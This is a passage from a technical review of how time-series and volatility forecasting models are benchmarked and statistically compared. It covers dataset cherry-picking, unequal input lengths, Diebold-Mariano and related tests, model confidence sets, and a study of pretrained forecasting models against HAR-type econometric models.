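Sitaula and Opitz found one such reversal among 180 one-layer recurrent networks. The lowest error was 52.99, just below persistence, but the averages for the six designs ranged from 56.16 to 58.79. They also trained the three-layer network ten more times. The errors averaged 53.97 with a standard deviation of 0.37, for which the formula predicts a best run of 53.40. The actual best was 53.24. The formula fails for unstable designs, such as one with a standard deviation of 7.06. That would imply a best run near 44, so a few very bad runs must have caused most of the spread.

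Averaging the forecasts of several runs reduces the effect of luck without selecting among the runs. Combining ten runs gave an RMSE of 53.90 for the LSTM and 53.71 for the three-layer network. Both are still higher than the RMSE of persistence, although the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The text gives the three-layer network's average as 54.62 in one place, while the tables give 53.97. The designs in the table were also the best of their families on the test data, which slightly overstates their performance. Neither point changes the unfavorable result for the networks. The study covers one index, one horizon and one test period, and provides little evidence about volatility, where persistence is easier to beat.

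### Was the fall from 55 to 34 measured?

Sitaula and Opitz attribute the much lower errors in earlier papers to three practices. They say that smoothing the test prices with a wavelet transform before scoring lowers the RMSE by 10 to 20 points. Reporting the best run lowers it by another 1 to 3. Leaving out the persistence baseline does not change the RMSE but hides that it is unimpressive. Together, they write, these practices can lower the reported error from about 55 points to 34.

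That fall is an estimate, because they report no run on smoothed prices. Their two ranges add up to between 11 and 23 points, so the result could lie anywhere from 32 to 44. They make a larger claim in the introduction, that each practice alone can shift the RMSE by an order of magnitude, but nothing in their results supports it.

A simple calculation makes the estimate plausible. Suppose the index is a random walk on which persistence has an RMSE of 53.16, and a researcher replaces every close with the average of that day, the day before and the day after. Against this smoothed target, repeating today's actual close has an RMSE of 53.16 × √(5/9) = 39.6. Repeating today's smoothed value has an RMSE of 53.16 × √(1/3) = 30.7, partly because that value already contains tomorrow's close. A forecast can therefore reach an error of 30 to 40 points without any skill. Wavelets smooth differently,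 so the exact figures would change.

### Choosing the datasets

Suppose a researcher's method and a rival method are equally good, and each has an even chance of winning on any dataset. If the researcher tests both on eight datasets, there is a 64 per cent chance that their own method wins on at least four, and they can then publish four datasets on which it always wins. If the paper has to include six datasets, the chance of being able to report only wins falls to 14 per cent, and if it has to include all eight, to 0.4 per cent. If the researcher had chosen four datasets before testing, the chance would be 6 per cent.

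*Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque et al., 2025) measured how much the choice of datasets can change a method's rank. The study compared classical methods and neural networks on different selections from a varied set of benchmark datasets. It uses the term cherry-picking for both random and deliberate selection. With four well-chosen datasets, 46 per cent of the methods could be presented as the best and 77 per cent as among the top three, which matches 6 and 10 methods out of 13. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of wrongly naming a method the best by about 40 per cent.

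The 46 per cent counts methods for which a flattering selection exists. It does not show how many researchers went looking for one.

Researchers in long-horizon forecasting train networks on series such as electricity use, traffic and weather, and forecast up to 720 steps ahead. In *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025) retested five leading models. PatchTST, iTransformer and TimeXer are transformers, TimeMixer combines feedforward layers, and DLinear is little more than a linear regression. They tuned every model with 40 trials on each of 14 datasets, and trained over 3,500 networks. The table shows the share of MSE comparisons each model won in the paper that introduced it, and its average rank in the retest.

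| Model | Wins in its own paper, per cent | Average rank among the five |
|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 50.0 | 3.21 |
| PatchTST | 87.5 | 2.93 |
| TimeMixer | 93.8 | 3.00 |
| iTransformer | 33.3 | 2.93 |
| TimeXer | 85.7 | 2.93 |

Five equally good models would each have an average rank of 3.

An average rank can hide a large advantage on one dataset. iTransformer had an MSE of 1.69 on a health dataset called MotorImagery, where the other four models had between 3.6 and 4.6. This gave it clearly the lowest average MSE over all 14 datasets, at 0.57 against 0.71 for TimeXer. Without MotorImagery, the two were nearly level, at 0.48 for iTransformer and 0.49 for TimeXer. The advantage on MotorImagery may be real, but it isn't evidence of an advantage on the other 13 datasets.

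Researchers can also choose forecast horizons after seeing the scores. On six of the datasets, Brigato and colleagues dropped each of the four usual horizons in turn. TimeXer had the lowest MSE when they dropped the 96-step or the 192-step horizon, DLinear when they dropped the 336-step one and iTransformer when they dropped the 720-step one.

Grouping datasets can also change the count of wins. The iTransformer paper averaged the results on four similar datasets, all from electricity transformers, and counted them as one. This raised the model's share of wins from 33.3 to 71.4 per cent. The step is defensible, since counting the four separately is close to counting one dataset four times, but readers need to see both figures.

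Reporting only the best run can hide failed training. Brigato and colleagues list both the best of three runs and the average. On exchange rates, TimeMixer's best MSE was 1.40, but its average was 33,705 because some of its training had failed.

### Input length and other settings

A forecasting network takes in a fixed number of past values, and most papers on long-horizon forecasting set this number to 96 for every model. Using the same number for every model is unfair because models differ in how much history they can use.

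In *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets*, Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues (2025) used validation data to choose whether each model received 96, 192, 336, 512 or 720 past values. They also retuned the other settings for each model, dataset and horizon. They chose 96 in only 11 per cent of cases for models that forecast each series from its own past alone, and 96 or 192 in 55 per cent of cases for models that combine several series. On weather data, the transformer Crossformer clearly beat TimeMixer with 96 past values but lost to it with 336.

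With tuned input lengths, PatchTST had the best average rank, 2.14 among ten model variants, on seven standard datasets. Several later papers had reported beating it but had given it only a short input. For example, Abdelmalak and colleagues note that Tong and Yuan tried inputs of 480, 1,920 and 3,600 steps for their own method but left every baseline at 96.

Other differences are harder to spot. Moretti, Marisca and colleagues changed one design choice at a time in *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2025), a position paper for the 2026 ICML conference. One choice was whether a network that forecasts many series also has a few parameters specific to each series. iTransformer has no such parameters. TimeMixer does, but Moretti and colleagues found them only by reading its code. They ran both models with and without these parameters on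 the electricity use of 321 customers. The table gives the MSE for forecasts 96 steps ahead.

| Version | TimeMixer | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|
| With parameters for each series | 0.151 | 0.139 |
| Without them | 0.180 | 0.154 |

iTransformer wins both like-for-like comparisons by a wide margin. But if each model keeps its original design, TimeMixer wins by 0.151 to 0.154, and a reader would credit its architecture for the result.

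The choice of inputs also affects scores. The original PatchTST did not use calendar information such as the hour of the day, while iTransformer did. Adding it cut PatchTST's MSE on road traffic from 0.383 to 0.355.

Moretti and colleagues also replaced iTransformer's attention across series, the component meant to set it apart, with a plain feedforward layer. The MSE barely changed on three datasets and fell from 0.208 to 0.194 on the fourth. When they gave simple networks the same inputs and tuning as the leading models, the simple networks came close on all four datasets, though PatchTST kept a clear lead on traffic.

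Fair tuning and better datasets would be enough for someone who only needs a good forecast, and competitions that score whole models have driven progress in other fields. But a paper that claims its new component caused the improvement has to hold everything else fixed, and these experiments show that the usual comparison does not. The experiments use only three runs per model, but the differences quoted here are several times the variation between runs.

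### Linear models against transformers

The field's best-known dispute also involved uncontrolled settings. From 2021, researchers published a series of transformers for long-horizon forecasting, starting with Informer, and tested them on the same nine datasets. *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared them with models of a single linear layer, which compute each forecast as a weighted sum of past values. DLinear, the best known of these, first splits the series into a moving average and a remainder and fits one layer to each. The linear models beat all the earlier transformers. Zeng and colleagues argued that a transformer's attention mechanism ignores the order of its inputs, and that labelling positions, the usual remedy, only partly restores that order.

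Part of DLinear's lead over the transformers may have come from its longer input. According to Abdelmalak and colleagues, DLinear used 336 past values, while the transformers used their default of 96. PatchTST, a later transformer, used 336 or 512 and beat DLinear in most comparisons.

*Seeking SOTA* (Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2026) attributes the linear models' success to the datasets. Most of the nine have strong daily, weekly or yearly cycles that continue from the training period into the test period. Beyond these cycles, a complex network has little left to learn. This is why SparseTSF, a model with fewer than 1,000 parameters, does well on them.

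They also fitted autoregression, a linear regression on a series' own past values, to the four electricity-transformer datasets. The next table gives the MSE averaged over the four horizons, along with the scores Abdelmalak and colleagues got after tuning the input length.

| Model | ETTh1 | ETTh2 | ETTm1 | ETTm2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 0.396 | 0.340 | 0.357 | 0.255 |
| PatchTST, as Saqur and colleagues list it | 0.507 | 0.391 | 0.402 | 0.290 |
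| PatchTST, input length tuned | 0.422 | 0.365 | 0.356 | 0.258 |
| DLinear, original figures | 0.423 | 0.431 | 0.357 | 0.267 |
| DLinear, figures from a 2025 paper | 0.461 | 0.563 | 0.404 | 0.354 |
| DLinear, input length tuned | 0.423 | 0.507 | 0.359 | 0.289 |

Autoregression beats the listed PatchTST by 22 per cent on ETTh1, but the listed figures come from another paper's rerun. Its lead over the tuned version is 6 per cent, and the two models are level on the last two datasets. DLinear's MSE on ETTh2 ranges from 0.431 to 0.563 depending on who ran it. A researcher who copies baseline scores from earlier papers can choose among such figures, knowingly or not. Small gaps between copied scores mean little because the scores come from different experiments.

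As of 2026, linear models have outperformed the transformers they were meant to challenge. Informer's average MSE on ETTh1 is 1.04, more than twice that of autoregression. Newer networks do better. In the experiments by Moretti and colleagues, DLinear's MSE was 12 per cent higher than PatchTST's on electricity and 18 per cent higher on traffic. But a linear regression fitted separately to each series had the lowest MSE of all on weather, whose 21 variables measure different physical quantities.

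Pretrained models have also overtaken the simplest baselines. On *TS-Arena*'s energy data, 18 of 20 pretrained models ranked above a forecast that repeats the last seasonal cycle, with average scaled errors 15 to 30 per cent lower. These 2025 scores come from a backtest that included each model only from its release date. The baselines were all rules of thumb, with no autoregression or other fitted linear model, so the result does not show whether pretrained models beat a well-fitted linear model on this data.

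### Specialised models and specialised datasets

A model for share volatility does not need to forecast traffic, so testing it on a few selected datasets can be proper. Saqur and colleagues argue that averages over unrelated datasets favour general-purpose models. They compare this with Stein's paradox, a statistical result about estimating three or more quantities at once. Pulling all the estimates towards a common value can lower the total error, even though it may increase the error of one of them. A network trained on many kinds of series may likewise have the best average score and still be the wrong choice for the one series a user cares about.

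Abdelmalak and colleagues show how much the choice of datasets can change which models do better. In 21 of 28 comparisons on the seven standard datasets, models that treat each series separately beat versions that combine the series. On six simulated chaotic systems, such as a double pendulum, the versions that combine series won 18 of 24 comparisons. DLinear, which ranked in the middle on the standard datasets, came last on five of the six chaotic systems, and its error was 45 to 118 per cent higher than Crossformer's.

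Abdelmalak and colleagues chose the six systems because they suit models that combine series. This differs from cherry-picking because the criteria concern the data, not the scores. They wanted chaotic systems whose variables depend on one another, and they checked for this dependence by testing whether one series helps to predict another. With 96 past values, the average test statistic was 88.5 for the chaotic systems and 1.4 for the standard datasets. Applying a fixed cut-off to every system in the collection would have left even less room for choice.

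Conclusions have to be limited to the kind of data tested. If a network beats the baselines on chaotic systems, this shows that it can use links between series, but a volatility researcher still has to check whether such links exist between shares.

### Declaring the choices in advance

A researcher can prevent most of these problems by writing the choices down in a dated public file before computing any test score. For a volatility paper, the file might contain:

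| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Assets | All members of the Dow Jones index on 2 January 2018, each kept until its shares stop trading |
| Periods | Training to 2015, validation 2016 to 2017, test 2018 to 2025 |
| Target | Five-minute realized variance plus the squared overnight return |
| Score | QLIKE, averaged over shares with equal weights |
| Baselines | Log-HAR and GJR-GARCH, refitted daily on the latest 1,000 days |
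| Settings | 40 trials for every model, including input length, judged on validation data |
| Runs | Ten per network, with the average of their forecasts as the final forecast |
| Main comparison | Network against Log-HAR, one day ahead |

The last row matters because a paper with three horizons, two scores and four baselines contains 24 comparisons, and the network will probably win some of them by luck. The other comparisons can still appear as secondary results. If the researcher has to depart from the plan, for example because a data source closes, the paper should report the change and the reason.

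A researcher could have explored the data before writing a dated file, and everyone now knows that volatility jumped in March 2020. The *TS-Arena* protocol avoids this problem for live forecasts. The platform publishes the series, horizons and starting times in advance, then sends out the latest 1,000 values of each series at the start of each round. Participants must upload their forecasts before the next value arrives, 15 minutes or an hour later, and the platform rejects late uploads. It computes the scores once the last outcome is in.

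Researchers who have already finished their experiments can report every dataset and setting they tried, with the average and standard deviation over runs. They can also repeat the comparison leaving out one dataset at a time, as Brigato and colleagues did with MotorImagery, to check whether a single dataset decides the winner. Moretti and colleagues propose a one-page form to accompany each model, listing the input length, scaling, any calendar or other extra inputs, and which parameters the series share.

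## Testing whether a difference in error is real

Even if a researcher fixes every choice in advance, a network's average QLIKE could be 2 per cent below Log-HAR's by chance, since a different stretch of days would have given different averages. A statistical test estimates how often a gap that large would appear between two equally accurate forecasters. When Brini compared 17 volatility models, one foundation model had the lowest average QLIKE at every horizon, but on at least 94 per cent of the assets the tests could not rule out that Log-HAR was just as good.

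### The Diebold–Mariano test

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test for two forecasts in 1995. It needs only the two series of losses. For each day of the test period, the researcher calculates

dₜ = (loss of A on day t) − (loss of B on day t)

If A and B are equally accurate, dₜ averages zero in the long run. The statistic is

DM = d̄ / (s / √n)

where d̄ is the average of dₜ over n days and s is its long-run standard deviation, explained below. For equally accurate forecasters and a long test, DM roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so it falls outside ±1.96 about 5 per cent of the time.

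Suppose a 500-day test gives a mean difference of 0.03 in B's favour, with a long-run standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error is 0.5 / √500 = 0.0224, and DM is 0.03 / 0.0224 = 1.34. Equally good forecasters would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, 18 per cent of the time, so the result is not significant at the usual 5 per cent level. It does not show that A and B are equal either, because the 95 per cent interval for the true difference runs from −0.014 to 0.074, which includes both zero and a difference more than twice the one observed. With the same mean and standard deviation, B's lead would become significant after about 1,070 days.

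The long-run standard deviation allows for the fact that neighbouring days do not provide independent evidence. If A's forecasts are too low throughout a turbulent month, A loses on most days of that month for the same reason. The formula is

s² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₃ + …)

where γ₀ is the variance of dₜ and γₖ is the covariance between values k days apart. Suppose the ordinary standard deviation in the example is 0.3 and the autocorrelation of dₜ is 0.47 at one day, shrinking by the same factor with each further day. Then s is 0.5. A researcher who used 0.3 instead would get a DM of 2.24 and report a significant win for B.

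500 days of data are too few to estimate all these covariances. The usual solution, the Newey–West estimator, includes only a chosen number of lags and gives distant lags less weight. In the example, DM is 1.84 with one lag and 1.44 with eight, so using too few lags exaggerates the evidence. Patton and Sheppard set the number of lags to the cube root of the number of days, which is eight for 500 days. Brini uses one lag for forecasts one day ahead and 21 for forecasts 22 days ahead. Longer horizons need more lags because 22-day-ahead forecasts made on consecutive days share 21 days of unforeseen news. One lag may be too few even for next-day forecasts if one model tends to stay more accurate for weeks.

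Patton and Sheppard checked the test on simulated GARCH returns. When two forecasts were equally accurate, a QLIKE test at the 5 per cent level found a false difference 5 to 7 per cent of the time, close to the intended rate. Missing real differences was the bigger problem. With 250 days of squared returns as the target, the test identified the better forecast less than 20 per cent of the time, even when the other forecast's persistence was badly wrong. With realized variance from thirty-minute returns as the target, it identified the better forecast more than 80 per cent of the time when the other was the worst of those forecasts.

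With MSE on squared returns, the normal approximation also requires returns to have slightly more than eight finite moments, because the loss contains the fourth power of the return and its variance depends on the eighth. A Student's t distribution with six degrees of freedom fails this requirement, since only its moments below the sixth are finite. QLIKE contains only the squared return, so about four moments are enough.

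### Forecasts, models and methods

Diebold warned in a 2015 retrospective that the Diebold-Mariano test compares forecasts, not models. If a GARCH model fitted to 90 days of data loses to a neural network, the result applies only to those forecasts, and the same GARCH model fitted to ten years of data might have won. Diebold preferred to compare models on the full sample, because holding back a test period leaves less data for distinguishing between them.

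The distinction matters most when one model contains the other. GJR-GARCH reduces to GARCH(1,1) when its leverage term is zero, and HAR with the VIX reduces to HAR when the VIX coefficient is zero. If the extra term is useless, both models would make identical forecasts with unlimited data, and dₜ would be zero every day. With limited data, the larger model's estimate of the extra coefficient differs slightly from zero, which adds noise to its forecasts and raises its MSE. The DM statistic then no longer follows a normal distribution, and the comparison is biased towards the smaller model.

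Todd Clark and Kenneth West proposed a correction in 2007. Let e be the smaller model's error on a given day and g the amount by which the larger model's forecast exceeds the smaller one's. The larger model's error is e − g, and

e² − (e − g)² + g² = 2eg

The left side is the usual difference in squared errors plus g², which adjusts for the larger model's noise. The researcher averages this quantity over the test period, divides the average by its standard error and checks whether the result is significantly positive. As the right side shows, the average measures whether the larger model tends to move the forecast in the direction of the smaller model's error.

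For example, if the smaller model has an MSE of 1.00, the larger one has 1.01 and g² averages 0.04, the adjusted difference is 1.00 − 1.01 + 0.04 = 0.03 in the larger model's favour. A significant adjusted difference means that the extra term carries information, but the larger model as fitted can still forecast worse, as it does here. The correction is for squared error, so a researcher who scores on QLIKE cannot simply reuse it.

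In 2006, Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White proposed comparing whole forecasting methods, each consisting of an equation, a fitting window and an estimation procedure. The window must have a limited length so that estimation error doesn't vanish as the sample grows. The two forecasts then remain different even when one model contains the other, and the ordinary Diebold-Mariano statistic is still valid. The test helps someone choose a method to use with, say, 1,000 days of data, but a researcher who wants to know whether a network's architecture is better in principle needs another test.

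Their framework also allows the expected difference in loss to depend on something the forecaster already knows. Suppose a network's loss is 0.05 lower than HAR's after quiet days and 0.05 higher after turbulent days, and the two kinds of day are equally common. The average difference is zero, so a DM test finds no difference. A test conditional on recent volatility can detect the pattern, and a forecaster can then switch between the models. Brini found a similar pattern at the one-day horizon, where the best foundation model's advantage over Log-HAR came from calm periods and disappeared after days of high volatility.

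### Tests for many models

If 20 models are exactly as good as a benchmark, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of appearing significantly better, at least one will appear so 64 per cent of the time. White's reality check, published in 2000, corrects for this by comparing the best model's improvement over the benchmark with the improvement that the best of that many models would show by luck.

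The researcher calculates each rival's average gain over the benchmark and records the largest. They then draw blocks of consecutive days from the test period at random, with replacement, to build an artificial test of the same length. They recalculate each rival's gain on it, subtract that rival's gain in the real test so that its true advantage is zero, and record the largest result. After several thousand repetitions, the p-value is the share of artificial tests whose largest gain exceeds the largest gain in the real test. Every rival is evaluated on the same resampled days, so including 300 nearly identical GARCH variants raises the largest artificial gain little more than including one.

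Very poor, erratic models can stop the reality check from detecting a good one. Suppose model A has an average gain of 0.03 with a standard error of 0.01, and model B has an average gain of −1.5 with a standard error of 0.5. The reality check treats B as if its true gain were zero, so luck alone would give B a gain above 0.82 in 5 per cent of the artificial tests. A's gain of 0.03 is far below that, so it is not significant. Peter Hansen's 2005 test of superior predictive ability divides each gain by its standard error and drops models that are clearly worse than the benchmark. This removes B, and A's statistic of 3 exceeds the threshold of about 1.6, so its gain is significant.

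Both tests need a natural benchmark, and a significant result shows only that some rival beats it. The model confidence set, which Hansen, Lunde and James Nason published in 2011, needs no benchmark. The researcher tests whether all the models are equally accurate, removes one if the test rejects this, and repeats the test on the rest until it no longer rejects equal accuracy.

Suppose models A, B, C and D have average losses of 0.190, 0.194, 0.206 and 0.290. The statistic is the largest DM value among all pairs.

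| Round | Models left | Largest DM value | Threshold (10 per cent level) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 4.0 (A and D) | 2.3 | Remove D |
| 2 | A, B, C | 3.1 (A and C) | 2.05 | Remove C |
| 3 | A, B | 0.9 | 1.65 | Stop |

The 90 per cent confidence set consists of A and B. In real applications, the thresholds come from resampled blocks of days, as in the reality check. A short or noisy test leaves many models in the set, just as a small sample gives a wide confidence interval. A model can therefore be in the set because it forecasts well or because the evidence is too weak to exclude it.

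### Nine foundation models against eight econometric models

Brini's study applies these tests to volatility forecasts for 40 American shares, five currency pairs and five futures contracts. Each forecast is for a single day, one, five or 22 trading days ahead. The study uses the foundation models without further training.

The eight econometric models include HAR, Log-HAR and three extensions of HAR. HAR-J adds the part of the day's variance due to price jumps, HAR-RS separates the variance of rising and falling intervals, and HARQ gives today's value less weight when its measurement is noisy. The other three are ARMA, ARFIMA and the multiplicative error model (MEM). ARMA and ARFIMA are regressions on past log volatility and past errors, whose influence fades more slowly in ARFIMA. MEM is the GARCH(1,1) equation with realized volatility in place of the squared shock.

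Brini compared only models that forecast realized volatility directly. This excludes models that forecast from returns, such as ordinary GARCH and Realized GARCH, which adds realized variance to the GARCH equation. The results therefore can't show whether a network beats GARCH. The closest substitute, MEM, had a QLIKE 1.6 per cent higher than Log-HAR's at one day and 13 per cent higher at 22 days. A GARCH model on daily returns would probably do worse than MEM because it has less information about recent volatility.

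The table gives average losses over the 50 assets for some of the models. The MSE is for volatility, in millionths.

| Model | MSE, 1 day | MSE, 5 days | MSE, 22 days | QLIKE, 1 day | QLIKE, 5 days | QLIKE, 22 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-HAR | 31.5 | 46.0 | 64.2 | 0.194 | 0.289 | 0.507 |
| HAR | 31.6 | 47.8 | 78.8 | 0.194 | 0.292 | 0.544 |
| TTM | 31.5 | 45.2 | 59.7 | 0.190 | 0.285 | 0.499 |
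| TimesFM 2.5 | 30.8 | 45.7 | 61.1 | 0.193 | 0.307 | 0.587 |
| Chronos-Bolt (base) | 31.1 | 45.4 | 61.4 | 0.207 | 0.315 | 0.603 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 31.2 | 46.3 | 62.9 | 0.202 | 0.323 | 0.645 |
| Sundial | 31.8 | 47.4 | 62.8 | 0.193 | 0.314 | 0.608 |

At 22 days, six of the nine foundation models beat Log-HAR on MSE, but only IBM's Tiny Time Mixers (TTM), the smallest of the nine, beats it on QLIKE. Brini also divided each model's QLIKE by Log-HAR's on the same asset and averaged the ratios, so that every asset had equal weight. TTM's average ratios were 0.984, 0.989 and 0.988 at the three horizons, and it was the only model below 1 at all three.

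#### The level of the forecasts

The two losses disagree mainly because every model's variance forecasts are too low, and QLIKE penalizes low forecasts heavily. Most of these forecasts were made by squaring a volatility forecast, which understates the variance for the reason given in the section on the target. For next-day forecasts, the ratio of realized variance to the forecast averaged 1.05 for TTM, 1.13 for Log-HAR and 1.22 for Chronos-Bolt. TTM might therefore lead only because its forecasts are higher.

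To check this, Brini multiplied each variance forecast by the model's average ratio of realized to forecast variance over its last 250 scored forecasts, which a forecaster could have done at the time. The table compares the loss ratios before and after this adjustment. The adjusted ratios use the loss of Log-HAR, adjusted in the same way, as the denominator.

| Model | As issued: 1 day | 5 days | 22 days | Adjusted: 1 day | 5 days | 22 days |
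|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTM | 0.984 | 0.989 | 0.988 | 1.016 | 1.016 | 0.982 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.997 | 1.060 | 1.149 | 0.980 | 1.001 | 1.037 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 1.039 | 1.113 | 1.260 | 0.983 | 0.996 | 1.034 |
| Chronos-Bolt (base) | 1.065 | 1.088 | 1.180 | 0.991 | 0.985 | 1.031 |
| Sundial | 0.999 | 1.087 | 1.183 | 0.999 | 1.054 | 1.095 |
| HAR | 0.999 | 1.008 | 1.068 | 1.001 | 0.990 | 1.005 |
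| Lag-Llama | 1.535 | 1.588 | 1.024 | 1.582 | 1.626 | 1.096 |

After the adjustment, TTM loses its lead at one and five days, and TimesFM, Moirai 2.0 and Chronos-Bolt move ahead of Log-HAR at one day. TTM still leads at 22 days, but the adjustment raises Log-HAR's loss by about 12 per cent at that horizon and TTM's by a similar amount, probably because the last 250 days are a poor guide to the level a month ahead. The unadjusted forecasts are therefore the better ones to compare at 22 days. At one day, the adjustment lowers Log-HAR's loss by 2.4 per cent, which is enough for it to beat TTM as released.

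The ranking of the models also depends on the form of the input. When Brini gave the foundation models the logarithm of volatility, seven of the nine improved at the one-day horizon. Sundial's ratio fell from 0.999 to 0.975, below TTM's, and Sundial beat Log-HAR on 47 of the 50 assets. At the longer horizons, no foundation model with this input beat Log-HAR on average.

#### What the confidence sets contain

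Brini ran the confidence set procedure separately for each asset, using QLIKE loss at the 10 per cent level. The table shows how often each model stayed in the set, next to its loss ratio.

| Model | Loss ratio, 1 day | In the set, per cent | Loss ratio, 22 days | In the set, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTM | 0.984 | 100 | 0.988 | 100 |
| Log-HAR | 1.000 | 94 | 1.000 | 100 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.997 | 98 | 1.149 | 98 |
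| Moirai 2.0 | 1.039 | 18 | 1.260 | 54 |
| Chronos-Bolt (base) | 1.065 | 6 | 1.180 | 80 |
| HAR-J | 1.181 | 92 | 1.049 | 66 |
| Lag-Llama | 1.535 | 50 | 1.024 | 90 |

HAR-J's next-day loss is 18 per cent above Log-HAR's, but the procedure keeps HAR-J in the set for 92 per cent of assets. It drops Chronos-Bolt, whose loss is only 6.5 per cent above Log-HAR's, for nearly all of them. Chronos-Bolt's forecasts are slightly too low nearly all the time, so its excess loss is small but steady, which makes it easy to detect. Much of HAR-J's excess loss arose in 2020, when its loss was 84 per cent above Log-HAR's. A few very bad days raised the average difference but also its standard error, so the difference is harder to detect. At 22 days Chronos-Bolt is back in the set, although its loss ratio is worse, because losses at that horizon are much noisier. In both cases, a model's place in the set is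 a poor guide to how good its forecasts are.

In pairwise DM tests against each of 16 opponents on each of 50 assets, TTM had a significantly lower loss in 45 per cent of cases at one day, 57 per cent at five days and 23 per cent at 22 days. Log-HAR did so in 33, 48 and 27 per cent of cases. These counts overstate the evidence because the volatility of the 40 shares rises and falls together. A better approach is to average the loss difference across assets each day and run one DM test on the resulting series, as Brini does for the investor test below.

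The ranking also depended on the period. Before March 2020, HAR-J and HARQ had the lowest QLIKE at one day, and all three HAR extensions beat every other model at five and 22 days. From March 2020, TTM had the lowest QLIKE at every horizon.

#### Averaging two models

The equal-weight average of TTM's and Log-HAR's volatility forecasts had loss ratios of 0.978, 0.986 and 0.982, slightly below TTM's own. To see how an average can beat both its members, suppose the better model's errors have a standard deviation of 1, the other's have k, and their correlation is ρ. The average then has a squared error of

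(1 + k² + 2ρk) / 4

which is below 1 when ρ < (3 − k²) / (2k). For next-day forecasts, k was 1.008 and ρ was 0.973 for the median asset, so the average has a squared error of 0.994. The gain is real but tiny, because the two models make nearly the same mistakes.

An encompassing test checks whether one forecast adds information to another. In the simplest version, Patton and Sheppard regress the variance proxy on both forecasts and test whether one has a coefficient of 1 and the other 0. Brini uses a version for QLIKE and finds that, at the one-day horizon, each model carried information the other lacked for 24 of the 50 assets. However, after both models' levels were adjusted, the average of their forecasts had a loss 0.975 times that of the original Log-HAR, compared with 0.976 for the adjusted Log-HAR alone.

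Adding the combinations to the candidates also changed the confidence sets. Log-HAR's next-day inclusion rate fell from 94 to 58 per cent and TTM's from 100 to 90, though neither model's forecasts had changed. Saying that a model is in the confidence set therefore means little without a list of the models it was compared with.

#### Before and after the release date

A foundation model cannot have learned from data recorded after its developers last changed its weights. Brini therefore split the test data at the date of each model's weight file and measured whether the model performed worse after that date, relative to simple baselines. The baseline was the average loss of HAR, ARFIMA, ARMA and MEM, which use only past data. The change was not significant in any of the 27 tests, which covered nine models at three horizons.

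Results from after each model's last change are weak evidence that memorized data played no part, because they cover only 83 trading days for TimesFM 2.5 and 250 for TTM. The ratio of TTM's error to Log-HAR's rose from 0.980 before TTM's last change to 1.005 after it for next-day forecasts, and from 0.983 to 1.030 at 22 days. TTM lost its lead, but a year of data is too short to say whether the cause was chance, a change in the market or the end of an unfair advantage.

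#### Networks trained on one asset

Brini also fitted boosted trees, a feedforward network and an LSTM to each asset's own last 1,000 days, refitting them every 22 days. For next-day forecasts, their losses were respectively 17, 14 and 5 per cent above Log-HAR's, and the LSTM beat Log-HAR on only five assets. Infrequent refitting explains little of this gap, since Log-HAR was only 1.1 per cent worse when refitted every 22 days instead of daily. That small difference also adds to the doubt, raised in the section on baselines, about the large loss of accuracy that Audrino and Chassot found when HAR was refitted only every few days. At longer horizons, the networks did worse partly because they forecast the distant day directly, while Log-HAR reached it by forecasting one day at a time.

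TTM is also a small network, but it did much better than networks trained on a single asset, which suggests that its training on many other series helped. Further training on volatility did not help consistently. When Brini fine-tuned all of TTM's weights on thousands of American shares, its loss ratio for 2022 to 2026 rose from 0.983 to 0.999 at one day and fell from 0.989 to 0.972 at 22 days.

### Whether the difference matters to a user

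With enough data, a test can detect a difference in error that is too small to matter. Some researchers therefore use the forecasts to make decisions and measure the results.

#### An investor who targets constant volatility

Brini's investor holds one asset and cash, and moves money into the asset when the volatility forecast falls. The aim is an annual volatility of 20 per cent. Let q be the ratio of realized variance to the variance forecast. With Brini's assumptions about returns and risk aversion, the investor's benefit, as a percentage of wealth per year, is

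8 (√q − q/2)

A perfect forecast has q = 1 and earns 4 per cent. A variance forecast of half the outcome earns 3.31 per cent, and one of twice the outcome earns 3.66 per cent, so this measure, like QLIKE, penalises forecasts that are too low more than forecasts that are too high.

For daily trading without costs, Log-HAR earned 3.54 per cent and TTM 3.57 per cent. Before rounding, the gain was 2.1 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), or 210 dollars a year on a million dollars, and was statistically significant. At 22 days, the gain was 0.5 basis points and not significant. A perfect one-day forecast would have earned 46 basis points more than Log-HAR, so TTM closed about a twentieth of the gap.

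When trading costs are included, forecasts that cause less trading score better. When the investor paid the full spread between buying and selling prices on each trade, TTM's next-day gain over Log-HAR rose to 21 basis points, mostly because its forecasts moved less and caused fewer trades. The small version of Chronos-Bolt gained 23 basis points, although it had lost 4 before costs. The perfect forecast did worst, with 1.62 per cent, because it required huge daily trades. These numbers matter to an investor who trades on the forecasts, but they are misleading as a measure of forecast accuracy. The calculation also assumes that the asset's expected return rises in proportion to its volatility.

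#### Option portfolios

A straddle is a call option and a put option on the same share with the same strike price. It pays off when the share moves a long way in either direction, so its price depends on the volatility that buyers expect. A forecaster who expects more volatility than the price implies can buy straddles, and one who expects less can sell them.

Pollok used this to value forecasts for 1,078 companies that were in the S&P 500 at some point between 1993 and 2019. Each day, models fitted to the latest 250 days forecast the next day's realized variance, using data up to 3:55 p.m. to leave time to trade before the close. Pollok then sorted the shares by the difference between forecast and implied volatility and formed portfolios of straddles. No forecast clearly beat HAR on error, but some alternatives led to economically significant gains in portfolio returns. Pollok concludes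 that small improvements in accuracy can matter a great deal.

This kind of test can detect value that an average error doesn't show, because a trader needs to rank the shares correctly on the day, not predict the right level for each one. But traders may be unable to collect the gains. Pollok calculates returns at the midpoint between the buying and selling prices, and keeps options whose spread is up to half the midpoint. At the widest spread, someone who bought at the top and sold at the bottom the next day would lose 40 per cent even if prices hadn't moved. With a spread of 5 per cent, the loss would still be almost 5 per cent a day.

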